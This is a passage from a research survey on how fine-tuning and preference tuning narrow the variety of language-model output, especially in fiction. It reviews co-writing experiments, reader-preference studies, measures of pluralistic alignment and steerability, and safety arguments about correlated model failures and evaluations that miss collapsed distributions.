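More variety isn't always better, and a model can overshoot. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare how often two of a model's answers to the same prompt match with how often two people's answers do. Their collision ratio is

*R* = chance that two model answers match / chance that two human answers match

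A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. If people split evenly between two answers, two people give the same answer 50% of the time. If a model splits 90 to 10, two of its answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so *R* is 1.64. If people split 80 to 20 and the model splits evenly, *R* is 0.74.

The researchers fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough training data, the ratios for all four came close to 1. They repeated the experiment with human solutions to programming problems, using a structural similarity score instead of exact matches. The models' ratios began between 0.74 and 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them toward 1 from both sides.

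SFT therefore moves a model toward the variety in its training data, which doesn't always narrow its output. When Springer and colleagues restricted a training set of simple stories to fewer topics, the model trained with ordinary SFT also wrote stories on fewer topics. This fits the suggestion by Karouzos and colleagues that the choice of SFT data affects how much variety OLMo 3 loses. Preference tuning differs because more data brings the model closer to an optimum that can itself be narrower than people's preferences.

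Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the human and model distributions. This bound is useful for short survey answers but not for stories. If the divergence averages 0.01 per token, it adds up to 5 over a 500-token story. The square root of 5 is more than 2, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. A ratio of 1 also doesn't mean that the model's answers match people's, since a model that reversed an 80 to 20 split would still have a ratio of 1.

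The experiments didn't include fiction, but their method for comparing programs would also work well for stories. It ignores names and compares the tree of operations in each program, and researchers could similarly compare the sequence of plot functions in two stories. A test of any remedy could give the same prompts to human writers, the base model, and the tuned model with and without the remedy. Coders who didn't know the source of each story would record its events, and researchers would compare stories of similar quality. If a new prompt made the tuned model's plots as varied as people's, preference tuning would only have made those plots less likely. If retraining was necessary, comparing the new plots with the base model's would help show whether retraining had recovered old plots or taught new ones.

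## Experiments with people who write with these models and read the results

People who write with a language model can ignore or rewrite its ideas, so their work won't necessarily be as uniform as the model's. Experiments since 2023 have usually found that using a model still makes people's writing somewhat more alike. The average effect is small, and readers often prefer the individual stories written with a model's help.

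### Better stories that were more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, in which 293 people in the United Kingdom wrote eight-sentence adventure stories. Some wrote without AI, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI.

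Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than unaided stories and 9.0% higher for "usefulness," which here meant suitability for young readers and potential as a published book. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, and the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser compared each story's embedding with the average of the others in its group, on a scale of 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 points with up to five. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so if they were roughly normally distributed, these increases are about half a standard deviation. Everyone with the same topic received ideas from the same GPT-4 prompt, and the finished stories stayed close to those ideas.

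In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) studied whether brainstorming with ChatGPT narrows each person's ideas or makes different people's ideas more alike. They analyzed brainstorming by 33 people on tasks such as improving a stuffed toy or imagining what would happen if gravity suddenly weakened. Each person used ChatGPT for two tasks and, for two others, Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down."

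People's ideas were closer to the group's average with ChatGPT (a distance of 0.24) than with the cards (0.28), a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. Each person's list was about equally varied with either tool. ChatGPT therefore seems to have given similar ideas to different people, which users who see only their own list can't notice.

The evidence is fairly weak, though. The group difference was barely significant (p = 0.038), and the number of ideas that only one participant had didn't differ significantly between the tools. Nobody brainstormed without a tool, so the cards may have widened people's ideas more than ChatGPT narrowed them.

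### The comparison with a base model

Those two experiments can't show whether tuning matters, because neither included a base model. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) did include one. Padmakumar and He hired 38 freelance writers, who produced 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. The writers worked alone, with the GPT-3 base model davinci, or with InstructGPT (text-davinci-003), which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. When a writer pressed a key, the model offered five ways to continue the text.

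| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points, as a share of all key points | 79% | 78% | 74% |
| Overlap among the five suggested continuations | – | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than those written with GPT-3 or without a model, while the difference between the latter two groups wasn't significant. Heavier use of InstructGPT can't explain the result, because writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions they requested from each model, and each model supplied about a third of the text. The extra similarity came mainly from the text that InstructGPT contributed, since the phrases people wrote themselves were no more repetitive than those in the unaided essays.

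This contrast is more direct evidence about tuning than the other experiments provide, because the writers, topics and interface stayed the same while the model changed. But text-davinci-003 descended from code-davinci-002, not davinci, so the comparison combines the effects of SFT, preference tuning and a different base model.

The sample was also small, with ten essays per topic in each condition. Writers contributed about eight essays each on average, and each essay's score depended on the other essays on its topic. The main statistical tests nevertheless treated the scores as independent, which overstates the certainty of the results. The increase over writing alone was about a third as large with GPT-3 as with InstructGPT, so the study may have been too small to detect a modest effect of the base model. Argumentative essays also have no plot, so the result applies to fiction only by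 analogy.

### Newer models and lasting effects

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of people creating with AI. On average, AI use made the work more alike by 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores are roughly normally distributed, a random AI-assisted work would score as more similar to its group than a random unassisted one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. The effect was stronger in tasks that restricted the subject than in open-ended ones.

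At least one follow-up found no loss of variety. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) changed Doshi and Hauser's design by drawing on 300 plots from ten AI personas. Stories that people wrote from these plots were as varied as unaided stories. This supports the view that people's work converges because they receive similar ideas, not simply because they receive help.

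Writers' incentives matter too. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories in one experiment and 400 write product pitches in another. Half of the participants in each experiment could use GPT-5 Mini freely. Some participants could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality.

In the story experiment, 91% of the people with AI requested at least one full draft. These drafts were very similar, and many opened with a phrase like "I woke up." People rarely submitted them unchanged, and their edits restored much of the variety, but the finished work was still more alike than unaided work on most embedding measures. Rewarding originality made AI-assisted pitches significantly more varied. The stories also became more varied, but not significantly, with only 50 writers in each condition.

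Writers who were rewarded for originality kept using the model but copied less of its text. People with more AI experience relied on it more and produced more similar work, so familiarity alone may not solve the problem. The story writers had to plan before they could use the model, so the experiment shows more about how AI affects the telling of a story than the choice of plot.

It is less clear whether the effect lasts after people stop using the tool. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 college students through a seven-day experiment and a survey 30 days later. The students' creative gains disappeared without ChatGPT, but their ideas remained more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of a lasting effect, but told PsyPost that the evidence is preliminary. Padmakumar and He found no change in people's own phrasing, but each essay took only about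 15 minutes, which leaves little time for habits to form.

### What readers prefer

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, compared ten winning stories from a flash-fiction competition with stories by GPT-4o. The model reduced each winning story to a one-sentence premise, then wrote a new story from the premise alone. In the main study, 101 readers compared the paired stories without knowing who had written them, and they chose the AI story 67% of the time.

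The same readers chose the definition of kitsch that they most agreed with and judged which story was kitschier:

| Reader's definition of kitsch | Judged the AI story kitschier |
|---|---|
| Emotionally charged content | 85% |
| Easy to read and instantly accessible | 71% |
| Niche taste | 42% |
| Bad art | 32% |

The first two definitions match academic accounts of kitsch. Readers who used the second definition preferred the AI story 80% of the time when they found it kitschier, but only 52% of the time when they found the human story kitschier. This suggests these readers liked the AI stories partly because the stories were easy to read.

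In one pair, the human story is about a man who drinks on a park bench for hours, with nobody left to go home to. GPT-4o's version has a grieving father clutching his daughter's stuffed lion, and ends with his resolve to honor her memory by changing. However, the premise GPT-4o worked from already mentioned "heartbreaking guilt and despair," so the method may have encouraged sentimentality. Klinge and colleagues attribute the stories' appeal partly to RLHF, but they didn't test a base model.

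Expert readers can have very different tastes from lay readers. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative-writing programs, imitate well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and examples. The writers also judged the passages, though never their own, and preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI passages. They mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while the experts looked at voice, imagery and syntax.

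Chakrabarty and Dhillon then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The experts now preferred the AI passage in 62% of cases. Further training a preference-tuned model on one author's books can therefore largely remove the style that experts dislike. But the instructions specified what happened in each passage, so the experiment did not test whether fine-tuning would produce more varied plots.

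Labels may not change readers' choices much either. In *Know Your Author* (2026), readers rated short stories 4.72 on average when they were labeled human-written and 4.52 when they were labeled AI-written. The difference wasn't significant, but with about 250 readers, the study could have missed a modest drop in ratings from the AI label.

### How each reader can gain while the collection narrows

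These preferences create a conflict that Doshi and Hauser compare to a social dilemma. Readers may like a writer's work better if the writer uses AI, but if most writers use it, their work as a whole becomes less varied.

Ratings of single stories can miss this loss, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reader gets 5 points from an unaided story and 5.4 from an AI-assisted one, an 8% advantage. The unaided stories all have different plots, the assisted ones share ten equally common plots, and a story whose plot the reader has already met is worth half as much. Someone who reads two stories gets more from the assisted ones, 10.5 points against 10. Someone who reads ten assisted stories meets only about 6.5 different plots on average and gets less, 44.6 points against 50. The actual narrowing in these experiments was much milder, but a person who rates one story or compares one pair can't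 notice repetition that builds up over many.

Writers may not notice the benefit that is supposed to persuade them to use AI. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, people with access to AI didn't rate their own stories as more novel or useful than unaided writers rated theirs. The most creative writers gained least, so they have the least reason to adopt the model's ideas. If readers mostly choose work by these writers, what they read could remain more varied than the full set of stories produced.

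### From short tasks to a literary culture

The laboratory tasks leave out most of literary culture. An eight-sentence story has little room for subplots, and a paid participant doesn't spend months revising or work with an editor. Participants also can't see one another's stories, whereas published authors can notice that a plot has become common and write something different. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier experiments covered only a few fixed combinations of tasks, AI systems and users.

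Readers' preferences between short passages may not hold for books. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), avid readers preferred human translations of 8,000-word book excerpts, although the AI versions scored higher on every automatic measure. Translation keeps the plot fixed, so this is only indirect evidence about fiction a model writes from scratch.

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined actual sales outside the laboratory. The researchers ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels and other works of fiction sold on Amazon since 2023. In 20% of the books, the software attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI. These books accounted for only 12.1% of sales around the time of their release, but their share of quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023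 to about 20% by mid-2026.

On average, buyers don't favor these books as strongly as lay readers favor AI passages in experiments. Low production costs may be a stronger incentive to publish them than any advantage in quality. Among books with no detected AI text, revenue per book also fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. If lower earnings drive authors out, the market could lose variety even if those authors never use AI. The study is observational, so other market changes may have contributed to the decline.

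The study didn't measure whether the books' plots converged. Among top sellers, those with substantial AI text contained more rare phrases from existing books, but a novel can borrow phrases from many sources and still have an unusual plot. Coding the plots of these books, and of similar ones published before 2022, would provide more direct evidence.

Even that comparison would miss fiction that is never sold. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) finds that some people already use models to generate stories for themselves, and raises the worry that these readers lose contact with another human mind. Their reading could become more uniform even if what authors publish stays the same.

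## Whether convergence matters for value pluralism and safety

Similar stories may bore readers without threatening value pluralism, the aim that AI models represent or serve people with differing values and perspectives. The worry about pluralism depends on four further claims: stories convey values, many people receive the same default stories, repeated defaults narrow what people encounter or believe, and users can't easily get anything else. Most of the relevant evidence comes from opinion questions, so applying it to fiction involves some guesswork.

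### From a stock plot to a narrower range of views

Stories carry values. The village festivals in GPT-4o mini's stories, for example, present stability as better than change. But the same plot can support opposite views. Suppose a newcomer to a mill town persuades the workers to strike, and the town prospers. If the newcomer instead persuades them to call off a strike, and the town prospers, the plot is the same but the message is the opposite. Stories with very different plots can also convey the same value, such as obedience to elders.

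Plot similarity is therefore a poor proxy for lost viewpoints. A better measure would record which side of a value conflict each story favors and which kinds of people and relationships it includes. In the fan-fiction comparison by Yang and colleagues, for example, relationships between a man and a woman were 6 percentage points more common in the human passages that one model's stories covered than in those they missed. Relationships between two men were 3 points less common, a difference that could be due to chance. The first gap varied in size between models.

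Good evidence supports the claim that many people receive the same defaults when their prompts are identical, since even models from different companies give similar answers to the same prompt. Real requests often include names, characters and circumstances that make the stories differ, so people probably encounter less similarity in practice. Researchers could measure this directly by comparing the stories that different users receive for their own requests.

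There is less evidence about what repeated defaults do to people. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) connects homogenization to "knowledge collapse," a gradual narrowing of the information available to people. It also draws on agenda-setting, the theory that the topics prominent in the media influence what the public considers important. Both ideas concern information, and applying them to fiction is a further step. In the co-writing experiments, people's work became slightly more alike, but the experiments didn't test whether readers' values did. People will plausibly encounter fewer perspectives in fiction, but it is conjecture that their beliefs will narrow as a result. Testing this would require giving some readers months of stories with one outlook and others a mixture, then comparing how much opinions vary within each group.

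Peter and colleagues also offer a way to identify which ideas a model stops mentioning after post-training, which a single diversity score can't show. They asked base and post-trained models from eight families for solutions to climate change, using 64 wordings and collecting 50 answers per wording. They sorted the proposals into 48 topics and used a statistical model to estimate how post-training changed the frequency of each topic. The same method would work for fiction if researchers sorted stories by the position they take on a conflict, such as duty to family against personal freedom.

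### Three meanings of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to be pluralistic. The first, Overton pluralism, is named after the "Overton window," the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable. The paper counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of people agree with it.

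| Form of pluralism | What the model must do | Does a stock plot violate it? | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Present the whole range of reasonable answers | Only if the stories leave out reasonable views | The share of reasonable views that appear |
| Steerable | Faithfully reflect a requested perspective | Only if the plot returns when a user asks for something that rules it out | How well stories follow such requests |
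| Distributional | Give each answer as often as a chosen population does | Yes, if that population's stories are more varied | The gap between the model's and people's shares |

A model that reuses a stock plot most clearly violates distributional pluralism about plots. Whether it also violates distributional pluralism about values depends on the outlooks its stories express. If a model's stories were always about a strike but favored the strikers as often as a chosen population would, the plots would be uniform, but the views expressed would match that population's.

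Overton pluralism, which means presenting all reasonable answers, is hard to apply to fiction because a user usually wants one story. But a single story can present several views, for instance if two sisters argue over whether to sell the family farm and the story leaves the question open. The narrators of the machine-written stories in StoryScope often comment on the theme, so those stories seem less likely to leave such questions open.

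Any claim about pluralism also has to specify whose views count. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example in which 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose option A. A model that reverses the two percentages matches the combined population's 50% exactly but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. They add that varied answers may include views nobody in the population holds, and that concentrated answers are appropriate where people agree.

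A survey of 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related areas found only 29 that specified both a form of pluralism and a group of real people clearly enough for its main comparison. Four of those tested Overton pluralism, in which a model presents the full range of reasonable views, but none tested it by country or subgroup. Current research therefore provides little evidence about which groups' views disappear when a model leaves out part of that range.

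### Opinions and concepts before and after tuning

Sorensen and colleagues used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution, to compare several models' answers to multiple-choice opinion questions with those of people in the United States, Japan and Germany. The distance from Americans' answers was larger for the tuned version than the base version of Llama 2 13B (0.53 versus 0.37) and Gemma 7B (0.52 versus 0.36). For GPT-3 the difference was small (0.42 versus 0.40), and on a personality questionnaire its tuned version matched people's answers more closely than its base version did.

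The base models were already a poor match before tuning made the match worse. The distance between Japanese and American answers was 0.26, and even the base models were farther from Americans than that. Two of the tuned models, Alpaca and the original Tulu, had gone through SFT but not preference tuning. They too were farther from people than their base model was, so preference tuning can't be the only cause.

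In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) studied conceptual diversity, the differences in how individuals think about the same thing. They compared ten open models in five pairs, each with one preference-tuned model and one that had less preference tuning or none. To simulate different people, they raised the temperature or added text to the prompt, such as a description of a person's age, hometown and job.

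In one task, 150 simulated people each named two colors for each of 199 words. If everyone shared the same associations, one person's two answers would differ about as much as two people's answers do. The diversity score measures how far the answers depart from that pattern. For example, if one person's answers to a word are 20 units apart and different people's are 40 apart on average, the score is (40 − 20)/√2, or about 14. Real people scored 15.82 on average, and no model came close. Preference-tuned models scored 0.495 lower than their counterparts on average. If the analysis used the same units, that difference is only about 3% of the human score, so most of the shortfall from human diversity was present without preference tuning.

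The other task asked which of two things is more like a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues used a clustering method to estimate the probability that a group holds more than one concept of a word. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored well below people, and preference tuning lowered the probability by a further 0.079 on average. Unlike people, the models generally showed no more diversity about politicians than about animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers may tune models more heavily on political subjects.

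Simulated people often disagreed at least as much as real people did, but they rarely formed distinct groups with different concepts. Much of this variety was closer to noise than to a range of viewpoints. A story generator could have the same problem if its endings varied at random and never reflected a coherent alternative outlook.

The study provides less evidence about human feedback than its title suggests. In four of the five model pairs, the tuned model was trained on judgments made by AI models. Only the pair of Llama 2 and its chat version tested human feedback, and Murthy and colleagues left the untuned Llama out of both analyses because it gave too many invalid answers. In some pairs, different developers trained the two models, so they may differ in more than preference tuning. Among the exceptions, the Gemma pair didn't show the usual drop at higher temperatures, and some models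 named a wider range of tones for the word "skin" than the human participants did.

The 78% fall in embedding distance on contested topics in OLMo 3 fits these results, but embeddings also reflect style. Labeling the position each answer takes would show how much of the fall came from a loss of views.

### Whether users can still ask for something else

A narrow default would matter less if users could easily get a different outlook by asking or by giving examples. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving examples works. They gave base and tuned models a task description and some examples, such as one person's answers to survey questions, and had the models predict the next answer. Tuned models were significantly less accurate than base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in 7. But they mostly did as well or better on ordinary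 tests of knowledge and ability, so they hadn't lost the general ability to learn from examples.

When Gemma 3 12B predicted individuals' answers to a survey of values, the tuned model was only slightly less accurate than the base model (40.4% versus 42.1%). But the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's real answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. That is equivalent to the probability falling from about 22% to under 2%. The tuned model gave almost no probability to answers other than its top guess. The comparison uses finished models, so it can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of SFT. A new kind of SFT, which uses many examples from each of a varied set of sources, brought the loss down to 1.36, below the base model's.

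In experiments that pushed models toward one side of cultural-value questions, Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models would still follow direct requests for either side. Each question describes an everyday decision, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible, and offers one action for each side. For example, a question about collectivism and individualism counted as steerable only if the model chose the collectivist action when told to prioritize the group and the individualist action when told to prioritize personal choice. They also tested recognition, meaning whether the model could tell which action fits which side. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 on questions that weren't used in training. The last column shows results after a further round of training on recognition questions alone.

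| Measure | Before | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows requests for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes which action fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows the requested side in its own words (1 to 7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The drop from 88% to 0.9% is so large partly because the scoring gives zero to a model that always chooses the trained side, even though such a model follows half of all requests. When the model answered in its own words, which is closer to writing a story, its answers to requests for the opposing side still scored 5.12 after SFT, on a scale where 4 is neutral. Users could still get the other view, though in a weaker form.

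RLHF did more damage to free-form answers. The average for both sides fell to between 4.3 and 5.5, depending on β. But at some settings about a third of the answers were malformed, so part of the drop may reflect general damage to the model.

Dierking and colleagues' tests of DPO on GPT-4.1 mini show that a model's default doesn't determine whether it can depart from that default when asked. The β values given here are the inverse of those they report. With a strong penalty (β = 2), the model nearly always chose the trained side by default but still followed requests for both sides on more than 80% of questions. At β = 0.05, within the usual range, it did so on fewer than 25%. Measuring only default stories can't distinguish these two models.

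Recognition training restored steerability without removing the default, so the lost ability was easy to recover. Dierking and colleagues suggest that models fail to follow a perspective mainly because they no longer recognize it. This explanation fits their own test on political survey questions less well, because recognition rose from 13% to 33% after one-sided SFT while steerability fell from 46% to 31%.

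Real training data rarely favor one side so consistently. When Dierking and colleagues used RLHF with data in which 75% of the preferences favored the trained side, the model chose that side 93% of the time at the weakest penalty, about as often as with unanimous data. With a 55% majority, it did so 70% of the time. Narrow majorities grew, but far less than the formula for the optimum predicts from the raters' shares, because the reward model had learned almost no difference between the two sides.

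None of these experiments used stories. To test this directly, researchers could ask a model to write the same story from opposing outlooks, then have readers who hold each outlook judge whether the story represents it fairly. They should also include requests that rule out the stock plot, such as a request for a story in which the old tradition should be abandoned.

### When a narrow default is the right one

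Much narrowing is deliberate. Peter and colleagues accept that post-training should make answers less toxic and more accurate, which shrinks the range of likely outputs. Applying distributional pluralism everywhere would also have drawbacks. Sorensen and colleagues point out in their roadmap that a model that matched a population's opinions would repeat harmful ones in proportion to how common they are.

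*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) proposes that models lose only low-quality information in alignment. It also observes that tuned models write longer answers, so one response may contain information that a base model would spread over several. If so, comparing separate answers would overstate the loss of viewpoints. This argument is more convincing for advice than for fiction, because a longer story doesn't necessarily contain more viewpoints.

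Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward a range of views directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using RLHF to train a single small model to present several perspectives. Whether RLHF narrows the range of viewpoints therefore depends on what developers reward.

For a single user, variety across samples may have little value. A parent who asks for a bedtime story about honesty wants one good story, not a one-in-ten chance of a story that rewards lying. Steerability seems more useful. Dierking and colleagues compare a narrow default to recommending a recipe with meat, which is harmless if the assistant changes the recipe when it learns that the user is vegan. Yang and colleagues also caution that covering more of what people write isn't automatically desirable, and leave researchers and the communities concerned to decide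 whether it is.

Steerability helps only users who know what to ask for. Someone who has read only stories in which the village revives its traditions may not think to request one in which leaving home is the right choice. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often people specify an outlook, which researchers could estimate from real requests. Steerability matters more than varied defaults if most people do, but if most just ask for a story, the default determines what they read.

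Developers could also set the mix of default perspectives explicitly. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty for departing from a chosen mix, and prove that the best model under it gives each perspective a share proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − *w*) × (target share)^*w*

where *w* is between 0 and 1 and grows with the strength of the penalty. Suppose ordinary RLHF would give one outlook 98% of the stories and the target is 60%. At *w* = 0.5, that outlook gets about 90%, and the other gets 10% instead of 2%. Within each outlook, the model still favors the answers that earn the highest rewards. Tests so far cover only two settings with one small model, and someone still has to choose the target. The method could also preserve a mix of outlooks while every story with a given outlook had the same plot.

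### Three arguments about safety

*Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) describes a possible trade-off between safety as value alignment and "other notions of safety," including diversity of thought. Whether the loss of diversity is a safety problem depends partly on how safety is defined. Other arguments link convergence to more familiar kinds of failure.

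One safety concern is that similar models will fail alike. Suppose five models each make a mistake on 10% of cases, and a developer uses the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.9% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, it is wrong in 10%, and the extra models add nothing. The same problem arises when one model checks another's work. Models from different companies plausibly share safety failures, since they share training data and methods. But it is a conjecture that similar stories predict shared failures, because two models could both often write about lighthouses and have unrelated security flaws. The suitable measure compares how often models fail the same safety tests with how often they would do so by chance, given their separate failure rates.

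Another argument is that training on synthetic data, meaning text written by models, will narrow later models. Peter and colleagues cite several experiments in which training on such text reduced diversity. The effect could become severe if each generation of models sharpens the preferences of the last. For example, if two outlooks start at 60% and 40%, and each generation squares the previous shares and rescales them, the more common outlook rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. But developers also filter synthetic text and mix it with human writing. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper, cited by Murthy and colleagues, that keeping real data alongside synthetic data can prevent collapse. Training on synthetic text is plausibly already narrowing fiction, given how common the name Elara is in OLMo 3's post-training stories, but nobody has shown that it removes viewpoints.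 Researchers could test this by training successive models on different mixtures of human and synthetic stories and tracking the share of each outlook.

The third argument is that evaluating outputs one at a time can't detect a collapsed distribution, which is true by logic and needs no experiment. This matters for viewpoints as well as plots, because a model that always takes the same side of a contested question can pass all tests of whether each answer is reasonable.

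*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a report of a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its output fell by a factor of 6.5. The evidence is second-hand, and the original study's author also helped check Bajaj's data, so the case illustrates how accuracy scores can miss a loss of diversity but does not show how common this is. The claim that such blind spots have caused serious harm through lost diversity is still conjecture.

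Evaluators can easily detect this failure by sampling repeatedly. If a view should appear in 10% of answers, 29 independent answers give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating its share accurately requires many more answers, and evaluators have to decide beforehand which views to look for.
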